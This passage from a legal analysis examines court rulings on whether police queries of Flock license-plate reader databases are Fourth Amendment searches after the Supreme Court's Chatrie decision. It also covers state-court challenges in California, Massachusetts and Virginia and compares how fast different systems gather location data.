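Davis ruled five months before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, and the drivers filed their opening brief between the two decisions. The brief's citations to *Chatrie* therefore refer to the Fourth Circuit's 2025 decision, especially a separate opinion by Judge James Wynn. He wrote that *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case had created a test with several factors. That test is much like the three questions the drivers propose. Only some of the judges joined Wynn's opinion, and the Supreme Court's opinion now matters far more.

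The new ruling undercuts Davis's test. Two hours of phone data shows only a small part of a person's movements, but six justices agreed that police conducted a search when they obtained it. Kagan's point that police can't know beforehand what they will find supports the drivers' view that judges should look at what a system can do. It also makes it harder to defend Norfolk's network by counting how often the cameras recorded a car.

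Norfolk can still argue that Google's data tracked people indoors, while its cameras record only cars on public roads. Standing may help the city even more. Police in *Chatrie* conducted a search when they obtained records from Google. The nearest equivalent in Norfolk is a database query, which Davis said the drivers could not challenge. The Fourth Circuit could accept that license-plate searches sometimes need a warrant and still let the city keep photographing cars.

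The case is before the Fourth Circuit as No. 26-1227. A published decision for the drivers would bind federal judges in Virginia, West Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas, and could force cities there to redesign or shut down their networks.

Another appeals court may affect the reasoning sooner. Bilyk (2026), in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate cameras*, reported in September that the federal appeals court in Chicago was about to consider a challenge to Illinois's plate readers. The case is apparently *Scholl*, which Davis relied on for standing and the comparison with *Carpenter*.

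## Federal criminal cases in which plate-reader evidence was allowed

About three weeks before Hill ruled in *Kyle*, Judge Virginia Phillips of the Central District of California reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Riley*. Orin Kerr, writing for Reason, called *Riley* the first decision he knew of since *Chatrie* on whether police use of Flock cameras is a search.

### Eight photographs in California

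Police investigating two kidnappings queried the Flock cameras of two California cities and got four photographs from each. The pictures showed some of the defendant's travels in a Dodge Charger and a Chevrolet Malibu.

Phillips distinguished *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* mainly by the amount of data. Phone records had given police what the Supreme Court called "near perfect surveillance," and she found that eight photographs fell far short of that. Police could infer part of Riley's route, but no evidence suggested that they could work out all of it, even with information from other sources. The pictures also revealed nothing about his family, politics, religion or sex life. She found no dragnet surveillance of the kind that Rehnquist had left for a later case in *Knotts*.

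This reasoning fits *Carpenter* better than *Chatrie*, where Kagan refused to make the answer depend on how much police learned. An officer who types in a plate doesn't know whether Flock will return four photographs or 400, but Phillips judged the queries largely by their results. The best defense of Phillips's approach is that Kagan was writing about phones, which people carry indoors, and did not overrule *Knotts*. The amount of data may therefore still matter for cars.

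It is harder to defend her finding that the record did not show that police could use the plate data to reconstruct Riley's comings and goings "with no real effort." Eight photographs may well be too few to reconstruct much, but a query takes seconds and little effort.

Phillips and Hill could both be right if the amount of plate-reader data matters. Phillips limited her ruling to the evidence in front of her, and Hill's case involved more than 50 sightings from several states. An appeals court could decide that the lookup was a search in Hill's case but not in Phillips's. Kerr doubts that judges will adopt that distinction. In his lecture for Stanford Law School, he predicted that courts would divide sharply and move toward the extremes over time.

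The investigators in *Riley* also had a much better reason to look than Alaniz did. That would matter if a query were a search, though it doesn't affect whether a query is one. Detectives who had connected a car to a kidnapping could probably have gotten a warrant, and if a victim was still missing, they might not have needed one under the emergency exception. Even if the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, disagreed with Phillips, it could let prosecutors use the photographs.

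### Three earlier rulings in Oklahoma

When Flock's spokesperson said that Hill had gone against recent decisions in Oklahoma, the company probably meant three that appear on its own list of favorable cases. Flock Safety includes one from each of the state's three federal districts:

| Case | District | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Acosta* | Northern | August 22, 2025 |
| *United States v. Brown* | Western | August 25, 2025 |
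| *United States v. Schoggins* | Eastern | January 28, 2026 |

Constantin counted the same number of federal courts in Oklahoma that had ruled the other way. *Acosta* is the most awkward for Hill because it came from her own district only 13 months before *Kyle*.

All three judges ruled before *Chatrie*, the last by five months. Flock's list does not give their reasons, but they would have had to rely mainly on *Knotts*, *Jones* and *Carpenter*. Prosecutors could still argue then that *Carpenter* protected only long and nearly complete records, so Hill faced a somewhat different legal question from her colleagues. They might have given the same answer anyway, as Phillips did, but nobody can cite their decisions as rejecting *Chatrie*.

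Flock's list also includes a 2025 ruling from Kansas and a 2024 ruling from Utah. Both states are in the Tenth Circuit, which would hear an appeal in *Kyle*. That makes five trial-court decisions for the government from within that circuit.

### Three photographs near Richmond

In October 2024, a federal judge in Richmond, Virginia, decided *United States v. Martin*, a good example of how most courts approached plate readers before *Chatrie*. Kumiko Martin Jr., who faced robbery charges, asked the judge to exclude all evidence derived from the Flock system, according to the decision by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia.

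The investigation began with security footage from a Valero gas station, which showed the suspect's car and its distinctive stickers but not its color or plate number. According to the opinion, as quoted in Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough*, an officer named Redford searched Flock by description. The system went back 30 days and returned 2,500 photographs, the most it would show for one search. Redford went through them by hand and found two of the car, which he recognized by its stickers. These photographs showed that the car was gold and showed its plate number.

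Police obtained three photographs of Martin's car from the 30 days. Redford could search 188 public and private cameras across three counties around Richmond, only slightly more than the city of Norfolk has. The judge held that three pictures did not let police follow the whole of Martin's movements, so obtaining them was not a search.

Three photographs of the outside of a car in a month reveal very little about its driver, and a judge who compares them with the 12,898 location points in *Carpenter* will almost certainly find for the government. But that comparison leaves out most of what Redford did. He looked at nearly 2,500 photographs of other cars, whose drivers had no known connection to the robbery. Martin could not object on their behalf, and they presumably never learned of the search.

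The judge limited the ruling to the number of cameras around Richmond and the number of photographs of Martin's car at the time, and wrote that he "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities." *Martin* is therefore weak support for the claim that police never need a warrant to search Flock. It doesn't cover a month-long trail across several states, which the judge was not asked to consider.

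Techdirt, which is critical of Flock, thought courts were unlikely to find that this kind of after-the-fact tracking violated the Fourth Amendment. That prediction held in nearly every federal case for about two years, until Hill's decision.

### A robbery appeal in Texas

On October 5, 2026, four days after *Kyle*, three judges of the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals heard a case that seems to involve much more travel data than *Martin* or *Riley*. Runnels (2026), in *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search*, reported that police used Flock to link Charles Brownlee to five armed robberies in suburbs of Dallas and Fort Worth in 2024, and compiled a "pattern of life" from his trips past the cameras. District Judge Terry Means refused to exclude the Flock data. Brownlee, who is serving a 60-year sentence, wants the Fifth Circuit to overturn his conviction.

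His lawyer, Matthew Wright, told the judges that "no mortal human has ever possessed" the power to reconstruct anyone's movements so quickly. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas man seeks to have armed robbery conviction tossed* (2026), a reprint of the same news story, Wright said that police had found a needle in a haystack in two and a half hours without first knowing which needle they wanted. This shows both why police value the system and why Brownlee objects to it. Without Flock, detectives might have needed weeks to connect five robberies in different suburbs, while the robber remained free.

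Brownlee's brief also argued that Flock is harder to avoid than phone tracking, because Texans can leave a phone at home but can rarely manage without a car. This is a good reply to the claim that drivers choose to expose themselves, but it doesn't address the other difference from phone tracking, which is that a car stays outside when its driver goes indoors.

Justice Department attorney Michael Weisbuch called Flock's data "episodic." He argued that photographs from separate cameras are pieces of evidence from public roads and do not amount to following a car. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod said she expected cameras on every street corner soon and asked him how many it would take to turn episodes into constant surveillance. "We're trying to figure out whether or not we're there," she said, "and when is the tipping point."

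Weisbuch avoided Elrod's question by not giving a number and saying that legislators were better placed to decide. He said the political process was a more suitable check than a mistaken extension of the Fourth Amendment. Legislators can restrict plate readers, but the Fourth Amendment exists partly to limit what they may allow police to do, so judges still have to decide where its protection starts. Elrod's question does not show how she will vote, but it suggests that she takes seriously the possibility that a large enough network would need a warrant. Davis also accepted that possibility in the Norfolk case.

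### The precedent Brownlee has to get around

Unlike Hill, the judges in Brownlee's case have a plate-reader decision from their own court to consider. In *United States v. Porter*, decided on March 17, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld a conviction in a case that began with a hot-list alert in Gautier, Mississippi. In January 2024, a plate reader detected a car associated with Elijah Porter, who was wanted for aggravated assault, and Officer Charles Hoggard got an alert on his phone. Hoggard found and stopped the car. He saw a Glock pistol under the driver's seat, fitted with a switch that turned it into a machine gun.

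Hoggard estimated that Gautier had no more than ten plate readers. The court thought this system was closer to the beeper in *Knotts* than to phone records, because it reported a car's position only when the car passed a reader. The court noted that Hoggard had received earlier alerts for Porter's car, that day and the day before, and had failed to find it in heavy traffic.

This last point is less convincing than it looks. Hoggard's trouble in traffic shows that an alert is an unreliable way to catch a moving car, but it is little evidence of how well an officer could use the stored sightings to work out where the car had been. The court acknowledged that the system let police look up past movements without having chosen a suspect in advance, but thought ten cameras were too few for that to matter much.

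Under the Fifth Circuit's rule of orderliness, a three-judge panel cannot disregard an earlier panel's decision unless the law has since changed. Brownlee can therefore argue either that *Chatrie* changed the law or that his case is different enough that *Porter* does not control it.

The first option is weaker in the Fifth Circuit than elsewhere. That court had already decided in 2024 that police conduct a search when they get Google location data, and said that even a brief snapshot can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a mosque. The judges in *Porter* cited that decision and still thought plate readers were different. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* mostly confirmed what they already believed about phones, so it does not clearly undermine what they said about cars.

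The facts are more favorable to Brownlee. Texas has an estimated 13,000 Flock cameras, and although only some are in the suburbs where police tracked him, the network there is presumably far larger than Gautier's ten. Hoggard used the system to find a wanted man's car on the day he stopped it, whereas the Texas police assembled a record of Brownlee's past movements. Elrod's question about a tipping point makes sense only if *Porter* did not settle the matter for networks of every size.

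Porter has asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. Justice Samuel Alito extended his deadline from June 15 to July 15, 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Porter v. United States* (2026), and *Chatrie* was decided between those dates. The petition, listed in SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on July 20, 2026* (2026), asks about an officer's access to a plate-reader database that "indiscriminately collects and stores" location history. The justices often send such cases back for reconsideration in light of a new decision. News outlets do not appear to have reported what the justices did with Porter's petition, but Weisbuch was still relying on *Porter* in October.

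The Fifth Circuit had apparently not ruled on Brownlee's appeal by early December. A published opinion would bind every federal trial judge in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Even if the court rules that police needed a warrant, Brownlee could still lose under the good-faith exception, because police searched for him in 2024, when almost no court had required one.

### An Alabama judge's reply to Hill

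Within weeks of Hill's ruling in *Kyle*, a defendant in Alabama charged with transporting a minor across state lines for sexual activity relied on the decision to challenge a plate-reader query. He asked Judge Bill Lewis to exclude evidence from the query and everything it had led to. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reported on November 25 that Lewis refused and called Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. At least two federal trial judges have now sided with police since *Chatrie*.

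Lewis relied on the line from *Knotts* that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in going from one place to another. He wrote that Flock does not track anyone around the clock and only gives "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time." The system records a person only when they drive past a camera, and it keeps only a small amount of information.

All of that was also true of each of Kyle's 50 sightings. But Hill reasoned that enough snapshots, stored together and searchable by plate, can show a month of someone's travels. Sanders did not report how many sightings police obtained in the Alabama case. If there were only a few, Lewis could have ruled the same way without disagreeing with Hill.

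Lewis also objected to a passage in which Hill had warned that plate readers might spread until they resembled "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city." He wrote that judges must decide on present facts and may not speculate about Flock's future capabilities. He took this almost word for word from *Martin*, but used it to dismiss a concern that the technology would change, whereas the judge in Richmond had used it to keep his ruling narrow in case it did. Lewis's criticism of the drone passage is fair, but Hill's decision did not depend on that prediction, because Alaniz already had the month of sightings that troubled her.

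The Eleventh Circuit may soon settle the question for Alabama, Georgia and Florida. On July 29, 2026, it heard the appeal of Robert Slaybaugh, whose challenge to plate-reader evidence had failed in an Alabama federal court a year earlier. Kerr wrote in mid-September that the court had not yet ruled. In February, the State of Georgia (2026) and 15 other states had filed a brief supporting the prosecution.

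### What Flock's count includes

On the day Norfolk won its case in January 2026, Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, said that "over 30 state and federal courts" had found that fixed plate readers do not infringe on a reasonable expectation of privacy (GlobeNewswire, *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology*, 2026).

The count in Haley's statement is accurate. The company's published list, updated in August 2026, contains 44 rulings, with three from federal appeals courts, 29 from federal district courts and 12 from state courts. Just over 30 different courts issued the 35 rulings that date from the day of Haley's statement or earlier. In August, Flock knew of only one contrary ruling, by a state judge in Virginia. In *Rinaldi v. Sylvester* (2025), a federal judge in New York surveyed the cases and also found that nearly every court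 to consider database queries had held that they were not searches.

Some of the entries are weaker than the total implies. The Ninth Circuit case, *United States v. Yang* (2020), is listed because of a separate opinion by one judge, Carlos Bea. The majority ruled against Yang because he was driving an overdue rental car and so could not claim privacy in its location. It did not decide whether plate-reader queries are searches. An Arizona defendant named Sidor seems to account for two entries, one from a state appeals court and one from a federal court that later reviewed his case. The Eleventh Circuit's entry, from 2011, predates *Jones*, and a Montana ruling from 2015 predates *Carpenter*.

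In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio considered plate-reader searches in a robbery investigation and called the constitutional question "close and difficult." Flock counts the ruling the same as any other.

Every federal decision on the list came before *Chatrie*. The only entry after it is from a South Carolina appeals court, which ruled two days later.

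The list is also a poor guide to what judges think of long historical queries, because it does not give the number of sightings in each case. The few cases whose facts are well known are not much like *Kyle*. *Martin* involved three photographs, *Porter* began with an alert, and in the Norfolk case police had looked up the drivers only in connection with the lawsuit. Some of the other cases may involve a month or more of records, but Haley's total counts them together with single alerts and challenges to whole camera networks, so it can't show how many judges would have approved Alaniz's search.

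## State courts in California, Massachusetts and Virginia

A driver who loses under the Fourth Amendment can sometimes win under a state constitution. In *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that police had violated the state constitution by getting a lawyer's bank records through an informal request to the bank. Two years later, in *Miller*, the US Supreme Court decided that the Fourth Amendment gives bank customers no such protection, but the protection under California's constitution remained in force. The US Supreme Court cannot review a state ruling that clearly rests on the state's own constitution. A state's highest court could therefore require warrants for plate searches even if federal appeals courts rejected Hill's reasoning.

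### San Jose's stored records

San Jose tried out four Flock cameras at one intersection in 2021 and now has 474. In November 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the ACLU of Northern California sued the city, its police chief and its mayor in state court. The groups represent two nonprofits, the Services, Immigrant Rights and Education Network (SIREN) and the California chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations. Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026) lists immigration enforcement and harassment of protesters among the possible misuses of the data.

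The groups wanted a court order against searching the stored records without a warrant, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *SIREN v. City of San Jose*. They did not ask the court to remove any cameras. They relied on the California Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and on its explicit right to privacy, which has no counterpart in the US Constitution. California voters added the privacy right in 1972. It was meant to stop government and business from "collecting and stockpiling unnecessary information about us," according to a passage quoted in the Daily Journal's *Time to break up with license plate readers*.

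The groups also claimed that the city was spending taxpayers' money illegally, and EFF's *Opposition to Demurrer* (2026) points out that they pay city taxes. California lets taxpayers sue to stop illegal spending without showing the kind of personal injury that the Norfolk drivers lacked in federal court. Judge Davis held that those drivers could not challenge database searches because police had not looked up their cars.

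A civil suit is also the main way to enforce California's extra protections against police searches. In 1982, the state's voters approved Proposition 8, which generally stops judges from excluding evidence in a criminal trial unless the federal Constitution requires it. Even if a defendant in Kyle's position showed that a plate search violated the California Constitution, prosecutors could still use the drugs as evidence.

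When the groups sued, San Jose kept its plate records for a year. Few California agencies kept them that long, according to EFF's *Complaint* (2025). CAIR reported that the city council cut the period to 30 days in March 2026. The change weakened one of the groups' best arguments, although Hill later objected even to 30 days of records.

### Why the judge dismissed the state suit

The city filed a demurrer, a request to dismiss the case on the ground that the plaintiffs would have no valid claim even if all their allegations were true. Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj of Santa Clara County Superior Court therefore decided the case without the kind of expert evidence that Davis had considered in Norfolk. The Norfolk suit had survived a similar request at the same stage.

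For the privacy claim, the city relied on a three-part test from a 1994 case about drug testing of college athletes. The plaintiff must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances and a serious invasion of that privacy, according to the City of San Jose's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants’ Demurrer to Complaint* (2026). The city focused on the second part, arguing in its *Defendants’ Reply to Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Demurrer to Plaintiffs’ Complaint* (2026) that drivers generally cannot expect other people, including police, to ignore the location or appearance of their cars on public roads.

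The city also argued that its linked cameras should count as standard surveillance cameras, while EFF compared them to digital tracking, according to KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*. El-Hajj sided with the city in a tentative ruling in August 2026. He dismissed the suit on October 2, the day after Hill's decision in *Kyle*, as Menconi (2026) reported in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*.

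El-Hajj relied on a 2024 state appeals decision that San Diego's surveillance cameras did not invade privacy, according to KQED's *South Bay Judge Rules San José’s Flock Cameras Don’t Invade Privacy*. That case was apparently *People v. Cartwright*, in which police investigating a murder used video from streetlight cameras. The appeals court held that the defendant had no reasonable expectation of privacy on a public street.

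*Cartwright* doesn't fit the San Jose case very well. A detective who watches video from near a murder scene sees a few places around the time of a known crime, while a historical query can collect every recorded appearance of one car over a month, whether or not there has been a crime. *Cartwright* also came more than two years before *Chatrie*. And Proposition 8 made the Fourth Amendment the deciding standard in *Cartwright*, whereas the San Jose groups sued only under the California Constitution, which they say gives drivers more protection.

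El-Hajj had less freedom to disagree with *Cartwright* than these objections suggest, because a published decision by any California appeals court binds every trial judge in the state. He could have found that the decision did not cover searches of a plate database, but he could not reject it. The Sixth District Court of Appeal, which hears appeals from San Jose, could reject it, because California's appeals courts do not bind one another.

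The groups' lawyers, Nishar and Crocker (2026), argued in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that El-Hajj had ignored Supreme Court decisions on how much a person's accumulated data can reveal. They promised to appeal, and Cedar News reported on November 25 that the groups were appealing. Reason called El-Hajj's ruling much more typical of plate-reader cases than Hill's.

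### The federal suit against San Jose

Three San Jose residents, Tony Tan, Scott West and Colin Wolfson, filed a separate suit against the city in federal court on April 15, 2026. Their lawyers are from the Institute for Justice, which also represents the Norfolk drivers. The residents rely only on the Fourth Amendment and want to represent every San Jose resident the cameras have photographed driving since April 15, 2025.

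According to the Institute for Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the cameras collected more than 360 million images in 2024, or nearly a million a day, about one per resident. Officials across California searched the data almost 2.5 million times in the last six months of 2025. The complaint gives an average of more than 15,000 searches a day, but that total works out to about 13,600.

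The searches came from more than 1,000 San Jose police employees and hundreds of other government bodies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose*. Many of the searches probably had nothing to do with San Jose, because an officer elsewhere who searches all the available California networks also searches the city's records. The total therefore shows that many people can search the records, but it is a poor measure of how often anyone was looking for a San Jose driver.

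If police needed warrants for license-plate searches, judges could not realistically review thousands of applications a day, so police would have to give up most of the searches or rely on exceptions. A city could reasonably argue that this would severely limit a useful tool. The plaintiffs would answer that officers search so often because they don't have to justify their searches first.

The complaint also describes Flock tools that let an officer plot a car's sightings on a "Vehicle Journey Map," find vehicles that visited several chosen places, or run a "convoy analysis" to see which cars often travel near each other. Convoy analysis could reveal a driver's friends or colleagues even if no camera photographed them in the same car. Hill's reasoning concerned where one vehicle had been, and published accounts of *Kyle* do not mention Alaniz using any of these tools.

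The federal plaintiffs want a more drastic remedy than the state plaintiffs did. They ask for an order requiring San Jose to delete its images and data within 24 hours unless police have a warrant. The state plaintiffs' remedy would let police keep a month of records and get a warrant to search them. With 24-hour deletion, most records would be gone before detectives knew which car mattered, although alerts for stolen cars would still work.

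The residents base their broader request on the argument that the city conducts a search by tracking drivers and storing the results, whether or not an officer later looks at them. Under that argument, they do not need to show that anyone has looked up their cars, but they must persuade a judge that merely keeping the photographs violates the Fourth Amendment, and Hill did not hold that.

San Jose has nearly three times as many cameras as Norfolk, but the two networks have similar densities. San Jose covers about 180 square miles, so it has roughly 2.6 cameras per square mile, compared with about 2.7 in Norfolk. Density is only a rough guide, since much depends on where the cameras are and how far people drive, but a judge who accepted Davis's reasoning would not necessarily find San Jose's network more intrusive just because it has more cameras.

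The complaint puts more weight on the cameras' locations, which it says include residential streets and areas near immigration lawyers' offices and healthcare facilities. A camera on a quiet residential street narrows down a driver's destination much more than one on a freeway.

El-Hajj's decision does not control the federal suit, because he interpreted California's constitution and the residents rely on the federal one. The city can still cite his decision in support of its position. The federal case was assigned to Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi, and Menconi said in October that it was still pending. No ruling on the Fourth Amendment claim appears to have been reported by early December.

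### Private plate databases in California

California also has a statute on plate readers, SB 34, which covers private companies as well as police. In July 2026, a state appeals court ruled that plaintiffs cannot sue under it based only on a "subjective belief" that a data collector invaded their privacy, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Plaintiffs Must Show Actual Harm Under California's License Plate Scanner Law* (2026).

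*Mata v. Digital Recognition Network* concerns a private plate-data company, so it does not decide when police need a warrant. King (2026), in *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*, described a September filing in which ACLU affiliates and EFF urged the California Supreme Court to take the case. They argued that mass collection is itself the harm that the law was meant to prevent. Their argument has practical force because people usually don't find out who has looked up their cars, so they can rarely prove that a search harmed them.

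### Massachusetts: four cameras on two bridges

The highest court in Massachusetts gave the fullest state-court account of when using plate readers becomes a search in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020). Police on Cape Cod suspected Jason McCarthy of dealing drugs. Four cameras stood on the Bourne and Sagamore bridges, which carry the only roads between the Cape and the rest of the state. Police looked up how often his car had crossed the bridges over about three months. They also set up alerts for his plate, and one led to his arrest.

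McCarthy asked the court to exclude the plate data and the evidence from his arrest. The court accepted that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of his public movements, but held that police had not invaded it. Records from two bridges could show when he drove onto or off the Cape, but not where he went afterward.

Justice Frank Gaziano's opinion nevertheless said that with enough cameras in enough places, historical plate data would amount to a search. He saw many of the problems that the US Supreme Court had found with phone records in *Carpenter*, including the low cost and the ability to look into the past.

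Under *McCarthy*, a judge has to ask how detailed a picture of someone's movements the police obtained. The answer depends on how many cameras there are, where they are, and how long the data is kept. Gaziano wrote that cameras near a home or a place of worship reveal more about someone's life than cameras on a highway, and that a network covering every residential side street would reveal much more than one limited to main roads. Massachusetts's policy was to keep plate data for a year, which he thought was certainly long enough to raise constitutional concerns.

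The judge must also consider everything police collected or gained access to. If officers pull up 300 sightings and prosecutors show the jury three, the judge must consider all 300. Without this rule, prosecutors could make a very intrusive search look minor by using only the most incriminating photographs.

Gaziano applied similar reasoning to hot lists. If cameras were common enough, police could use alerts to locate a driver almost any time the person used a car. That would be much like making a phone reveal its location, which the Massachusetts court had held in 2019 was a search. Drivers in Massachusetts could therefore challenge alerts as well as historical queries, although police could still act without a warrant in an emergency.

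The opinion's main weakness is that it sets no threshold for when a warrant is required. Four cameras on two bridges were too few to require one, but it is unclear whether 40 cameras in a medium-sized town would be enough. An officer may also not know how many sightings a query will return before running it, and so may not know whether it requires a warrant. Gaziano declined to set a threshold because the facts before him did not require one.

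*Kyle* would be a harder case under this test than it appears from the number of sightings. Many of the cameras that photographed the Mazda were probably on highways, where Gaziano considered cameras less revealing. But together their records traced a long trip across several states, whereas the bridge cameras only showed McCarthy entering or leaving Cape Cod. San Jose's cameras near homes and healthcare facilities fit Gaziano's concerns better.

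The Massachusetts court has also limited other kinds of tracking. In *Commonwealth v. Augustine* (2014), four years before *Carpenter*, it required a warrant for two weeks of cell-site records under the state constitution. In *Commonwealth v. Mora*, four months after *McCarthy*, it held that police had conducted a search by aiming cameras at suspects' homes for months, even though the cameras recorded only what was visible from outside. Police who rely on *McCarthy* to justify a much larger Flock network are therefore taking a considerable risk.

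### Virginia's trial judges disagree

Virginia's courts generally read the search clause in the state constitution as giving the same protection as the Fourth Amendment. The judges who heard defendants' challenges to Flock evidence in Norfolk's state courts in 2024 were therefore deciding much the same question about the same cameras as Davis did later in federal court.

In May 2024, in *Commonwealth v. Bell*, Judge Jamilah LeCruise excluded the Flock evidence against a robbery defendant. She compared the system to GPS tracking and accepted the defense's description of it as a dragnet over the city. She was more concerned with what police could do with the whole network than with how many photographs of the defendant's car they had found. Hill took a similar approach in *Kyle*, though the evidence before her also included a month-long trail.

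The same Norfolk court refused to exclude Flock evidence in *Commonwealth v. Robinson*, also in 2024. So for a time, the outcome of a motion to exclude Flock evidence in Norfolk could depend on which judge heard it.

In October 2025, the Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed a trial judge's decision to exclude Flock evidence in another Norfolk case, *Commonwealth v. Church*. It held that Ronnie Church had no reasonable expectation of privacy in what the cameras had photographed on public streets. *Church* did not formally undo the ruling in *Bell*, a separate case, but it rejected the same conclusion about the same network. The court decided *Church* eight months before *Chatrie*, so a later defendant can argue that the law has changed.

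Virginia's highest court had earlier considered stored plate records under a state data-protection law. Harrison Neal sued the Fairfax County police after learning that they had twice recorded his car's plate. The department kept these records for 364 days. In 2020, the court ruled for the police because officers had to search a separate database to connect a plate with a person. That may have been a fair reading of the statute, but the same reasoning would be a weak defense against a constitutional claim.

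Tokson nevertheless saw recent state and federal cases as evidence that plate readers are unconstitutional. The Virginia decisions give him mixed support at best. *Bell* clearly supports his view, but *Church* is more recent and has more authority. *McCarthy* supports the idea that a large enough network needs limits, even though the defendant lost. In the months after *Chatrie*, the San Jose judge and an appeals court in South Carolina both ruled for the government.

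State judges in Virginia do not have to follow the Fourth Circuit's interpretation of the US Constitution. If the Fourth Circuit ruled for Schmidt and Arrington in the appeal over Norfolk's cameras, a federal judge could order Norfolk to change how it uses them, while state judges could still rely on *Church* to admit evidence from Flock searches elsewhere in Virginia.

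## Where a line could be drawn

Judges on both sides of the plate-reader dispute rely on the same few Supreme Court decisions, so much of their disagreement is about which facts matter. Four facts come up repeatedly: how much location data police obtained, how much the system could have revealed, how long a period it covered, and whether police already had a suspect.

| Case | Location records | Period | What the system covered | Known suspect? | A search? |
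|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | One trip, by beeper | A few hours | One drum | Yes | No |
| *Jones* (2012) | Over 2,000 pages of GPS data | 28 days | One Jeep | Yes | Yes |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | 12,898 | 127 days | Every customer's phone | Yes | Yes |
| *McCarthy* (2020) | Bridge crossings | About 3 months | Two bridges | Yes | No |
| *Martin* (2024) | 3 | 30 days | 188 cameras | No | No |
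| *Schmidt* (2026) | At least 475 and about 325 | About 4½ months | 75 camera clusters | No | No |
| *Porter* (2026) | A hot-list alert | One moment | About 10 cameras | Yes | No |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | About 60 | 2 hours | Over 500 million users | No | Yes |
| *Riley* (2026) | 8 | Not reported | Two cities' cameras | Apparently | No |
| *Kyle* (2026) | Just over 50 | 30 days | Cameras in several states | No | Yes |

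The figures for *Schmidt*, the Norfolk case, count photographs the cameras took of the two drivers, whether or not anyone looked at them.

### Which facts explain the results

Whether police had a suspect explains almost none of the difference in how these cases came out. The Supreme Court found a search both in Carpenter, where the defendant was a known suspect, and in Chatrie, where he was not. McCarthy, who was a known suspect, and Martin, who was not, both lost.

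Having a suspect matters more at the next stage, when a judge decides whether police have probable cause for a warrant. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that police usually have better ways to investigate someone they already suspect, such as asking for only that person's location.

The length of time the records cover is little better as a dividing line. Courts have treated obtaining two hours of Google data as a search, but not obtaining three months of bridge crossings. *Martin* and *Kyle* both involved 30 days of Flock records and had opposite outcomes.

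The amount of data fits the results surprisingly well. In the cases where police looked someone up and the approximate number of records is known, three and eight were too few, while about 50, about 60 and 12,898 were enough. A threshold anywhere from nine to 50 would produce all five results. With so few cases, two of which concern phones, the pattern could be a coincidence. But it is consistent with Tokson's study *The Aftermath of Carpenter* (2022), which found that the amount of data was one of the main influences on lower-court judges applying *Carpenter*.

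But the Supreme Court has rejected this test, at least for phones. Kagan wrote that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" police obtain. The important fact in *Chatrie* was that police could pick any two hours from a record of everything. "What matters is the capability of long-term surveillance," Kerr said of the decision, according to Stanford Law School's account of his lecture.

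"Capability" can mean what officers could learn by searching all of the existing system, which is what concerned Kagan, or what a larger system might reveal some day. Judges sometimes confuse the two. The judges in *Martin* and the Alabama case rightly refused to speculate about a larger system. Flock Safety similarly cites the Norfolk ruling for the principle that courts should consider how a system actually operates, not hypothetical uses. But Alaniz's month-long search across several states was a real use of the system.

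Davis and Hill both considered capability in the first sense but reached different results, partly because Davis looked at one city's cameras and Hill looked at everything Alaniz could search. Hill also put a lot of weight on the month that Alaniz's query covered, so *Kyle* depends on both duration and capability. It is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone.

### How long it takes to collect 60 records

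Police may have obtained about 60 location points for two hours of Chatrie's movements, while Flock gave Alaniz just over 50 for a month. The systems can also be compared by how long each would take to collect 60 records of one person.

| Data | Records per day | Time to collect 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatrie's phone (Google) | 720 | 2 hours |
| Carpenter's phone (cell towers) | 101 | About 14 hours |
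| Schmidt's car (Norfolk) | 3.2 | About 19 days |
| Arrington's car (Norfolk) | 2.1 | About 29 days |
| Kyle's car (several states) | 1.7 | About 36 days |
| Martin's car (Richmond area) | 0.1 | About 600 days |

By this measure, Google collected phone data more than 400 times as fast as Flock collected data on Kyle's car, and even the much cruder phone records in *Carpenter* accumulated about 60 times as fast as Flock's. If a court follows *Carpenter* and asks whether police captured the whole of someone's movements, these figures strongly favor the government.

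They also overstate the difference. A phone on a nightstand for eight hours would produce 240 Google readings, but they would all show the same bedroom and together reveal one private fact. A roadside camera usually photographs a car only while it is moving, so each sighting tends to show something new.

Counts also don't measure precision. The smallest area in which the cell-tower records placed Carpenter was more than 250 times as large as the circle in which Google could place Chatrie. Plate photographs are also far more precise than Carpenter's records, at least for the moment when the car passes the camera.

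A daily average also doesn't show where the cameras are. Cameras recorded Schmidt only 3.2 times a day on average, but his complaint says they catch "the start of nearly every trip" he makes, as quoted in BroBible's *Lawsuit Claims AI Surveillance Cameras With Automated License Plate Readers Are Unconstitutional*. If so, police can tell almost every time he leaves his neighborhood, information that would help anyone trying to learn when his house is empty. The same number of photographs from a busy highway across town would reveal much less.

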